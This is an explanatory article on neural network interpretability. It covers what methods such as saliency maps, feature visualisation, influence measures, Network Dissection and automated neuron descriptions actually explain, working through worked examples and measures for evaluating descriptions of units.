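# What an interpretability method explains: individual units, features, or class decisions in neural networks

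## The parts of a neural network that can be explained

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. People design the steps, but a training algorithm sets the numbers used in them, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer decides what any weight is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

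Gilpin, Bau and colleagues pointed out in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that a list of every operation and parameter in a neural network would be a complete explanation of it. Such a list would be useless to a human reader. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one image. Any explanation that a person can follow has to describe something smaller, and methods differ in what they describe. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* sorts methods for neural networks by the question each one answers, such as which features a network learned or how each pixel contributed to one prediction.

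### From pixels to feature maps

A neural network receives a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a cat as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 1,024 pixels. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses an image of this size to show how a convolutional neural network (CNN) works. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and many interpretability methods were first developed for them.

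A CNN's basic tool is the filter, a small block of weights. A filter in the first layer of this example covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 75 products and adds a learned number called the bias, which gives a single number for that patch. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right detects one kind of edge, because this number is large where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right, and close to the bias on an even patch of sky.

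The network then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a grid of 784 numbers, called a feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, which *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes as the fundamental principle of feature maps. The same detector therefore runs across the whole image, and every patch of every training image helps to train it. Six different filters produce six feature maps and require only 456 learned numbers.

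The network applies an activation function to each number before passing it on. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a step like this, several layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The second layer does to the six feature maps what the first did to the three colours. Its ten filters, each 5 by 5 by 6, produce ten maps of 24 by 24. Each number in these maps depends on a patch of the original photograph nine pixels wide, because it combines a 5 by 5 block of neighbouring positions, each of which covered a patch five pixels wide. Networks often add pooling layers, which shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. So the deeper the layer, the larger the part of the image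 that can affect any one number in it. According to *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), early layers usually pick up simple things such as edges, and later layers pick up more complex things such as car headlights.

### Neurons, maps and layers

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output for an image as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the filter, or channel. Each cell holds an activation, the number that one neuron outputs for that image. A neuron is one filter at one position, a feature map (or channel) is a slice of the cube with one filter at all positions, and a layer is the whole cube. In the example above, the first layer has 4,704 neurons in six feature maps.

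Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses "neuron" for a single cell, while Wang and colleagues use it for the component that outputs a whole map. "This neuron responds to dog ears" could therefore mean that it responds to ears at one spot in the image or anywhere in it.

"Unit" is the more useful general term. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses it for a neuron, a channel, and more broadly anything in the network that has a single numerical value for each input, including weighted combinations of neurons. A neuron already has such a value, but a feature map's 784 numbers must first be reduced to one, and there is more than one way to do that.

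The two common ways to reduce a unit's activation map to one number are the maximum and the mean. According to *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), the maximum reflects how strongly a feature appears at its strongest point, while the mean reflects how much of it there is across the image. Suppose that on one photograph a single cell of the map has the value 20 and the other 783 are zero, and that on a second photograph every cell has the value 1. By the maximum, the first photograph activates the unit 20 times as strongly as the second. By the mean, the second activates it about 39 times as strongly as the first. The choice of reduction, which readers seldom notice, therefore changes which images a researcher collects as those that "most activate" the unit, and perhaps what the researcher concludes the unit detects.

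Both reductions are valid. The maximum is suited to checking whether something is present at all, and the visualisation system *Summit* (2019) uses it to find the channels that matter most for each class. The mean is suited to textures and backgrounds, which cover a large area, but it cannot distinguish a strong response in one place from a faint one everywhere. For example, a map of 784 cells has the same mean whether one cell is 7.84 and the rest are zero or every cell is 0.01. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* also records the standard deviation to distinguish such cases.

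### Class scores and probabilities

After the last convolutional layer, fully connected layers usually convert the feature maps into class scores. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. The final layer has one neuron for each class, and that neuron's activation is the class score, or logit. Class scores can be any real number, including negative ones.

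To read the scores as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function. Write $S_c$ for the score of class $c$. The probability of that class is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) work through a case with three classes, in which the photograph shows a cat:

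| Class | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| Car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| Frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

This classifier gets the image wrong with some confidence. The table also shows that a score and a probability are different quantities. The car score depends on the image and the weights that lead to the car neuron, while the car probability also depends on the other two scores. If the cat score alone fell from 3.2 to 1.2, the probability of "car" would rise from 0.87 to about 0.98, although the car score would still be 5.1. An explanation of why the car probability is high may therefore have to include the cat score.

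### Two kinds of gradient

Many explanations are based on the gradient, which is a list of derivatives. A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes slightly. If raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the car score by 0.004, the derivative of the car score with respect to that red value is about 0.4. The gradient contains one such derivative for each quantity that could change. An algorithm called back-propagation computes them all in a single backward pass from the output to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the derivatives from the layer above by that layer's own derivatives.

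Training uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. The loss measures the network's error and is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the cat photograph, the loss is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. It would be zero if the network had given "cat" a probability of 1. Back-propagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training algorithm then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping the image fixed.

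Explanations often use the gradient with respect to the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the procedure as the same as in training, except that the weights keep their trained values and the image varies. For the small photograph, the input gradient of the car score is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Researchers can draw this gradient over the photograph as a saliency map, or use it to change an image step by step until the score is very high, which is the basis of visualisation by optimisation.

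The input gradient can be computed for quantities other than class scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists a neuron, a channel, a whole layer, a class score and a class probability as separate quantities that a researcher can increase by changing the image. The gradients for a neuron in the second layer and for the car score each contain 3,072 numbers and produce a picture the size of the photograph, so the two pictures look like the same kind of thing even though they explain different quantities.

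An input gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one particular image. Where ReLU has set a neuron to zero, the derivative through that neuron is also zero, even if a larger change to the image would switch the neuron on. A pixel with a derivative of zero might therefore still matter a good deal.

### The same parts in a language model

Since 2021 a different design, the transformer, has largely displaced CNNs in computer vision, and it also underlies today's language models. Most of the vocabulary carries over. A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of pixels, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary instead of class scores, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps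 in between. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Part of each layer is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that applies the same weights at every position, much as a filter does across an image. An MLP neuron therefore has one activation per token, and reducing these to a single number for a whole text again requires a choice, such as the maximum or the mean. The other part consists of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another and have no counterpart in the CNN above. A head outputs a list of numbers at each position instead of a single one, so Oikarinen and colleagues leave attention heads out of their definition of a unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies "neuron" much more broadly than just to the neurons of the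 MLP, using it for any single entry in the list of numbers that a layer or one of its parts outputs.

### One network, two explanations

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a CNN that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its classes include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", and nobody labelled airplanes in its training images. Yet unit 150, one of the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer, activates strongly on airplanes. A simple threshold on the map's maximum activation separated photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing would score 50%), on a dataset that the network had never trained on.

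In a hypothetical example, this network correctly labels a photograph of an empty runway as "runway", and a saliency map for the "runway" score is brightest over the tarmac and painted lines. One researcher reports that the network has learned to detect airplanes. A colleague cites the saliency map and replies that the network recognises runways by their tarmac and that airplanes are irrelevant.

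Both claims can be right, even though they seem to disagree. The claim about airplanes concerns the activation of unit 150 over many images. The claim about tarmac concerns the score of one class on one image. That score depends on hundreds of feature maps, and unit 150 may well be at zero when no airplane is in view. Bau and colleagues distinguish saliency maps, which show where a network looks, from their own method, which identifies what it is looking for. Even together, the two findings don't explain why the network scored "runway" higher than "airfield". Tarmac could raise both scores by the same amount, which would explain why each is high but not why one is higher.

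## How to say what an explanation is about

The two researchers in the runway example could have avoided their disagreement if each had named the quantity they were explaining. This quantity, called the explanation's target, is a single number that the network produces for each input, such as a unit's activation, a class score, or the difference between two class scores.

Related fields have their own words for what an explanation is about. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls what a method has to explain the "explanandum" and what the method outputs the "explanans". In its example, the explanandum is a CNN's classification of an image and the explanans is a heat map. "Target" is narrower than "explanandum", because an explanandum such as "the classification" could still mean a score, a probability or a lead over another class. "Estimand" is closer in meaning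 to "target". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term from statistics for the quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it exactly.

Many methods come without a statement of what they explain. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) criticizes researchers for often specifying only an algorithm, so that the method defines the problem it solves. Without a separate account of what a heat map should highlight, nobody can check whether it is correct.

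### Quantity, inputs and form

Naming the quantity being explained removes much of the confusion. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Why husky?" with "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and with the broader "Why dog?". A heat map that highlights fur texture might explain why a network chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose dog over cat.

The explanation must also specify which inputs it covers. Haufe and colleagues use the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global method gives the patient's age one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. Age could be important overall but hardly matter for a particular patient.

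An explanation may take the form of an image, a heat map or a sentence such as "this unit detects airplanes". Sentences are the easiest to read too much into. Researchers often test a written description of a feature by checking whether it predicts when the feature activates on new text, but Joshi and colleagues point out that success on that test doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role in the output.

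### One class score, two questions

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues asked two different questions about the same target. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and the target was $S_c(I)$, the score of class $c$ for an image $I$. One question was which image the network scores most highly for that class:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. Without this penalty, the search could often raise the score indefinitely by making the pixel values more extreme.

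They also asked which pixels of a particular photograph $I_0$ affect the score most. The answer comes from the input gradient at that photograph:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

To draw this as a saliency map, they took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour derivatives.

Both formulas hold the network's weights and the class fixed. The maximisation varies the image, so its result describes the class rather than any particular photograph. The gradient is computed for a fixed photograph and applies only to that photograph.

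### Why a linear model hides the difference

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the saliency map with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$. In such a model the two questions have essentially the same answer. The gradient is $w$ for every input. To find the maximising input, set the derivative of $w \cdot x + b - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ to zero:

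$$w - 2\lambda x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

The best input is the weight vector again, rescaled. (The saliency map as drawn loses part of this, because absolute values make a weight of −3 look as bright as a weight of +3.)

The weight vector $w$ is not necessarily the right explanation of a linear model. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model that must recover a number $y$ from two inputs. The first input is $y$ plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ perfectly by subtracting the second input from the first. The gradient and the maximising input therefore both give the two inputs equal size, even though the second input on its own carries no information about $y$.

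Haufe and colleagues give a medical version. Suppose that a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a substantial weight. That weight accurately describes how the model computes its output. A doctor who reads it as evidence that age is linked to the disease is mistaking a quantity inside the model for a fact about patients. The agreement between the two methods doesn't justify that reading.

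### A network small enough to check by hand

With even one ReLU in the network, the gradient and the maximising input can come apart. Consider a toy network that receives three numbers for each photograph, the amounts of stripes, grass and fur. For one photograph of a tiger they are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The network has two hidden units and two class scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{stripes} + \text{fur} - 1) = 0.6\\
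h_2 &= \text{grass} = 0.8\\
\text{tiger} &= 3h_1 + h_2 = 2.6\\
\text{tabby} &= h_1 + h_2 = 1.4
\end{aligned}
$$

Three possible targets are the activation of $h_1$, the tiger score, and the margin, which is the tiger score minus the tabby score. The table gives the answers to both of Simonyan and colleagues' questions for each target, using $\lambda = 0.25$ and listing the inputs in the order stripes, grass, fur.

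| Target | Value on this photograph | Gradient on this photograph | Maximising input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $h_1$ | 0.6 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Tiger score | 2.6 | (3, 1, 3) | (6, 2, 6) |
| Tiger-minus-tabby margin | 1.2 | (2, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 4) |

Whether grass matters to this network depends on what we are explaining. Grass has no effect on $h_1$. Removing it would lower the tiger score from 2.6 to 1.8, but it would also lower the tabby score by the same 0.8, from 1.4 to 0.6, so the tiger's lead would still be 1.2. Grass therefore counts towards tiger but plays no part in choosing tiger over tabby.

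On this photograph each maximising input is twice the gradient, as in a linear model, because $h_1$ is switched on and the network behaves linearly around that point. In a duller photograph with stripes 0.2, grass 0.8 and fur 0.3, stripes and fur add up to only 0.5, so $h_1$ is zero and both classes score 0.8. The gradient of the tiger score is now (0, 1, 0), and a saliency map would highlight only the grass. The maximising input is still (6, 2, 6), mostly stripes and fur, because it doesn't depend on the photograph. Both methods are correct, even though they produce different pictures.

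A search that starts from (0, 0, 0) and follows the gradient will never reach the maximising input, (6, 2, 6). At the start only grass has a non-zero derivative, so the search climbs to (0, 2, 0) and stops there. Simonyan and colleagues' procedure also starts from a zero image, and it finds an image that is only locally best, although their formula defines the best image overall.

### Quantity and distribution of interest

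Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, turn the choice of target and inputs into explicit settings of a formula. The quantity of interest, $f$, is the target. The distribution of interest, $P$, states which inputs the explanation covers and how much weight each one gets. A third setting, the slice, is the place where the researcher cuts the network in two. The part before the cut, $h$, turns an input $x$ into activations $z$, and the part after it, $g$, turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit $j$ at the cut is

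$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx.$$

This measure is the derivative of the target with respect to the unit's activation, averaged over the inputs in $P$. If $P$ contains a single photograph and the cut is at the pixels, it is the gradient used in Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map. If $P$ covers all photographs of cats, the result describes the class.

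In the toy network, weighting the two photographs equally gives influences of (1.5, 1, 1.5) on the tiger score. When the cut is moved to the hidden layer, $h_1$ has an influence of 3 on the tiger score and $h_2$ has an influence of 1. Their influences on the margin are 2 and 0. These hidden-layer influences are the same for both photographs, even the dull one, where $h_1$ is zero and adds nothing to the score. Influence here means sensitivity, which differs from a share of the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that the gradient is an answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not to what makes it a car.

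Leino and colleagues changed only the quantity of interest on VGG16, a widely used image classifier. For a photograph of a sports car, they first used the probability of "sports car". The two most influential units in one convolutional layer picked out a wheel and the side of the car. They then used the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", and the most influential unit picked out the hard top, which one would expect to separate the two classes. The evidence is only a handful of pictures.

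They also tested how much the distribution matters, on five randomly chosen classes. They switched off pixels or hidden units from the most influential to the least and recorded how fast the class output fell. For hidden units, a ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as one made separately for each image. This was not true for pixels, which they ranked with integrated gradients, a related method that averages gradients along a path of images. The difference makes sense because a tiger's stripes appear on different pixels in every photograph, but the same unit detects them. An explanation meant to cover a whole class therefore seems better stated in terms of internal units than pixels.

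Leino and colleagues prove that, for influence measured at the inputs, their formula is the only one that satisfies three axioms. One axiom requires that in a linear model each input's influence equals its weight. Whether to accept this axiom depends on the question being asked, and the proof doesn't establish which question to ask. The axiom is hard to dispute if the question is how the output depends on the inputs, but Kindermans and colleagues' noise example is a reason to reject it if the question is which inputs carry information about the label.

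The framework also applies to text. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses a quantity of interest to ask why a language model fills a blank with "is" instead of "are". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and defines an interpretability task by a distribution over questions, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The questions can include what would happen if someone set a unit to a given value. Once all three are fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, although several incompatible explanations may tie for best.

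### Feature visualisation and attribution

*Feature Visualization* divides much of the field into two threads. Feature visualisation generates examples to find out what a network, or a part of one, responds to. Attribution studies which part of a given example makes the network activate as it does. The article notes that the terminology is unsettled, and that some papers have used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

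Visualisation and attribution can each be applied to hidden features or to classes. Simonyan and colleagues' maximising images, for example, are visualisations of classes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied attribution to both targets. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at every position, the total activation of one feature map in the last convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The two targets gave different results on the same photograph. On a picture of a car, the map responded to text on the bodywork, whereas the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. On another picture, the map responded to faces and the classifier was sensitive to a dog.

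Software now routinely lets users choose what an explanation is about. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a library of the same name that can attribute a network's output to its inputs, a hidden neuron's activation to the inputs, or the output to the neurons of a hidden layer. The versions for hidden neurons and layers usually need only slight changes to the same algorithm.

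What separates the two threads is how they treat the input. Visualisation searches for one, and attribution starts from one that the researcher supplies. There is a continuous path between them, which Montavon and colleagues describe. Suppose that a search for a high-scoring image also pays a penalty $\eta \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$ for straying from a photograph $x_0$. With no other penalty, the solution satisfies

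$$x - x_0 = \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\nabla S_c(x),$$

where $\nabla S_c(x)$ is the gradient of the score at $x$. As $\eta$ grows, $x$ moves closer to $x_0$, and the change to the photograph becomes a faint copy of the gradient at $x_0$. The search for a typical member of the class has then turned into a saliency map. Montavon and colleagues note that the image itself becomes uninformative at that point, and that it makes more sense to ask which features of $x_0$ make it representative of the class.

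*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and edits it to increase a chosen target, which can be a class score, a neuron or a direction, while a penalty keeps the activations in a hidden layer close to their original values. For example, a photograph of an iguana raises several class scores in the classifier InceptionV1. A heat map can show which parts of the iguana each score depends on, and accentuation redraws the animal to show what the network responds to there. But the method will also add things that were never in the picture. When the researchers ran it on the class scores that the iguana lowered most, one result looked like a school bus, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To correct this, they used a heat map, scaled against many other images, as a mask, so that changes appear only where the original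 photograph had activated the target.

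## Single units and feature maps: what it means for a unit to detect something

An explanation of a single unit's activation is often a short phrase, such as "airplanes" for unit 150 of the scene classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a phrase as an approximation of the function from the network's input to the unit's activation. A good phrase lets someone who has never seen the unit's activations predict which inputs will activate it strongly.

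"This unit detects airplanes" means that the unit is active on all images of airplanes and on nothing else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) holds descriptions to this standard of "all and only". Descriptions of real units rarely meet it, so researchers measure how close they come. For each image in a set, they record the unit's activation and whether the concept is present. Many measures need a cut-off above which the unit counts as active, such as the top 5% of its activations. The result depends on the cut-off and the set of images, and the researcher chooses both.

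### Top-activating examples

The simplest way to describe a unit is to run many images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look for something the top few have in common. In 2015 Bolei Zhou's group had people label the 60 images that activated each unit most. The group called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top images shared a label.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar rule to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using about 720,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies, which makes it a Monarch detector under the 75% rule. But the collection contained another 1,182 Monarchs outside the top 60, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of them. A much lower cut-off would include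 most of the Monarchs, but about 99% of the photographs above it would show something else.

The top 60 photographs make up less than 0.01% of the collection, so they show very little about how the unit usually behaves. Gale and colleagues suggest that this unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. They concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology, but they think the word overstates how selective this unit is.

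### The pet unit

A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows what goes wrong when researchers check only the top images. Six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three and inactive on the rest, so the right description is "pet". Write $A$ for the set of images that activate the unit and $C$ for the set that show the concept. Three measures compare them:

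$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}.$$

Recall is the share of images activating the unit that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and contain the concept, divided by the number that do at least one.

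| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three images that activate the unit show animals. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo are also animals, but recall doesn't count them because they don't activate the unit. "Photograph" would have perfect recall too. "Dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, and precision doesn't count the cat because it isn't a dog. IoU counts every image that activates the unit or fits the description, so a description that is too broad or too narrow scores below 1, and only "pet" scores 1.

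Researchers use the names "recall" and "precision" in opposite ways. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, while others treat the unit as a classifier for the concept. The share of top images that show Monarchs is therefore "precision" in Gale and colleagues' paper but recall under the definitions above. Someone who looks only at top examples measures only recall. If the top 60 photographs count as active, the description "Monarch" has a recall of 0.98 but a precision and an IoU of 0.05.

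### Two checks on the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. The missing labels test takes a correct concept and erases its label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until about twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on units from vision and language networks, and on simulated units that matched a concept exactly. A measure passed only if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test.

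Five measures passed:

- IoU.
- The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
- The Pearson correlation between the activations and the concept labels.
- Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all cut-offs.

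Recall failed the extra labels test completely, since its score never fell. Precision failed the missing labels test, and plain accuracy failed both.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in one image in 10,000 and a unit matches it perfectly. Erasing half of the concept's labels lowers the accuracy of the description only from 1 to 0.99995, because nearly all images lack the concept and leave the unit inactive, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

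Unit 150's balanced accuracy of 85.6% has a similar weakness. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on airplanes with the success rate on everything else, so airplanes get half the weight however rare they are. The test images came from ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the threshold catches 85.6% of airplanes and excludes 85.6% of other images, then in a collection with equal numbers from each class, only about one in 85 images above the threshold shows an airplane. An activation just above the threshold is therefore not enough to conclude that the image shows an airplane.

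Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose function was already known, mostly output neurons for particular classes. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, although hidden units may behave differently from output neurons.

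### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person looking at top images with an automatic comparison. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. For each unit, the method has five steps:

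1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the IoU between the marked regions and the labelled regions, adding up pixels over the whole dataset.
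5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

IoU is a sound choice by the tests above, but a threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The threshold is therefore safe for comparing networks, but much less so for deciding what one unit does. In the 2020 version of the method, which labels pixels with a segmentation model and uses a 1% threshold, unit 150 counted as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.09. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, and none would have qualified as a bus detector under the 75% rule.

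The labels also depend on Broden's vocabulary. A unit that responds to something outside that vocabulary gets a poor score or a misleading label. Human raters looked at the image patches that most activated units in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns those units detect. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a related difficulty in language models. A researcher might look for a neuron that responds to capital letters, when a large model has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and all-caps shouting online.

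*Network Dissection* found that individual units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer line up with nameable concepts much more often than random mixtures of those units do, which supports the practice of describing single units. The researchers replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that later layers could exactly undo, so the network's classifications would stay the same. If concepts were spread evenly over all combinations of units, the number of different concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%.

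### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe a neuron without choosing from a fixed list of concepts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older, smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the describing model receives some text with the neuron's activation on each token, and is asked what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations on further text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

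Correlation is one of the five measures that passed, but it can fail depending on how the text is chosen. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. When Oikarinen and colleagues similarly drew half their samples from the strongest activations, correlation failed the extra labels test, because the oversampling made it behave more like recall. This helps explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the highest-confidence descriptions. Bills and colleagues had also noticed that descriptions were too broad.

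For describing units in vision models, methods based on large language models have not clearly improved on simpler ones. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on 100 units from each of two image classifiers. Paid raters marked which images contained the concept in each description. The researchers selected informative images from the whole dataset, then corrected for that selection to estimate the correlation between the unit's activation and the concept's presence over all images. A perfect description would score 1. The two methods based on large language models averaged about 0.12, and the best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.19.

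Those numbers are low partly because raters made mistakes on about 13% of images and partly because each description had to be a single concept, but the ranking is still informative. Linear Explanations picks its concept from a fixed list, but it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. The language models saw mainly the examples that activated a unit most strongly, and often wrote descriptions too specific to cover weaker ones. Their descriptions also varied more in quality from unit to unit.

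### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things, so no single concept describes them correctly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images generated to activate the unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which the paper treats as evidence against the unit detecting some subtle property they share.

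Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of car fronts, and on nothing else. As a description of this unit, "cat" has perfect precision but a recall and an IoU of only 0.5, and so does "car front". The accurate description is "cat or car front", which Oikarinen and colleagues' framework allows because a concept can be any text. But a strong activation does not indicate which of the two is present. This ambiguity is a bigger problem when a researcher tries to follow connections through the network. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

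A list of top examples can hide some of what a unit responds to. Suppose half the photographs that activate this unit show cats, with activations between 6 and 10, and the other half show car fronts, with activations between 3 and 5. If the list contains the top 1,000 photographs, every one may show a cat, and the unit will look like a cat detector. A collection without cars would hide the unit's response to them even if we also examined photographs with lower activations.

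*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples further down the activation range, taking 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's activations. The method sorts the excerpts into five groups by meaning and has a language model describe each group. An earlier analysis had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to have only one meaning. PRISM's descriptions for that neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an". Because the method always makes five groups, five descriptions alone are not evidence of five meanings, so the researchers also measure how similar the descriptions are. PRISM still misses anything that produces only weak activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons.

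Researchers sometimes cannot tell whether a unit has two meanings or one broad meaning. Bau and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They called these generalisations, and the first unit might detect four-legged animals in general. A researcher can test that idea by checking whether the unit also responds to cows and sheep in images other than those that suggested it.

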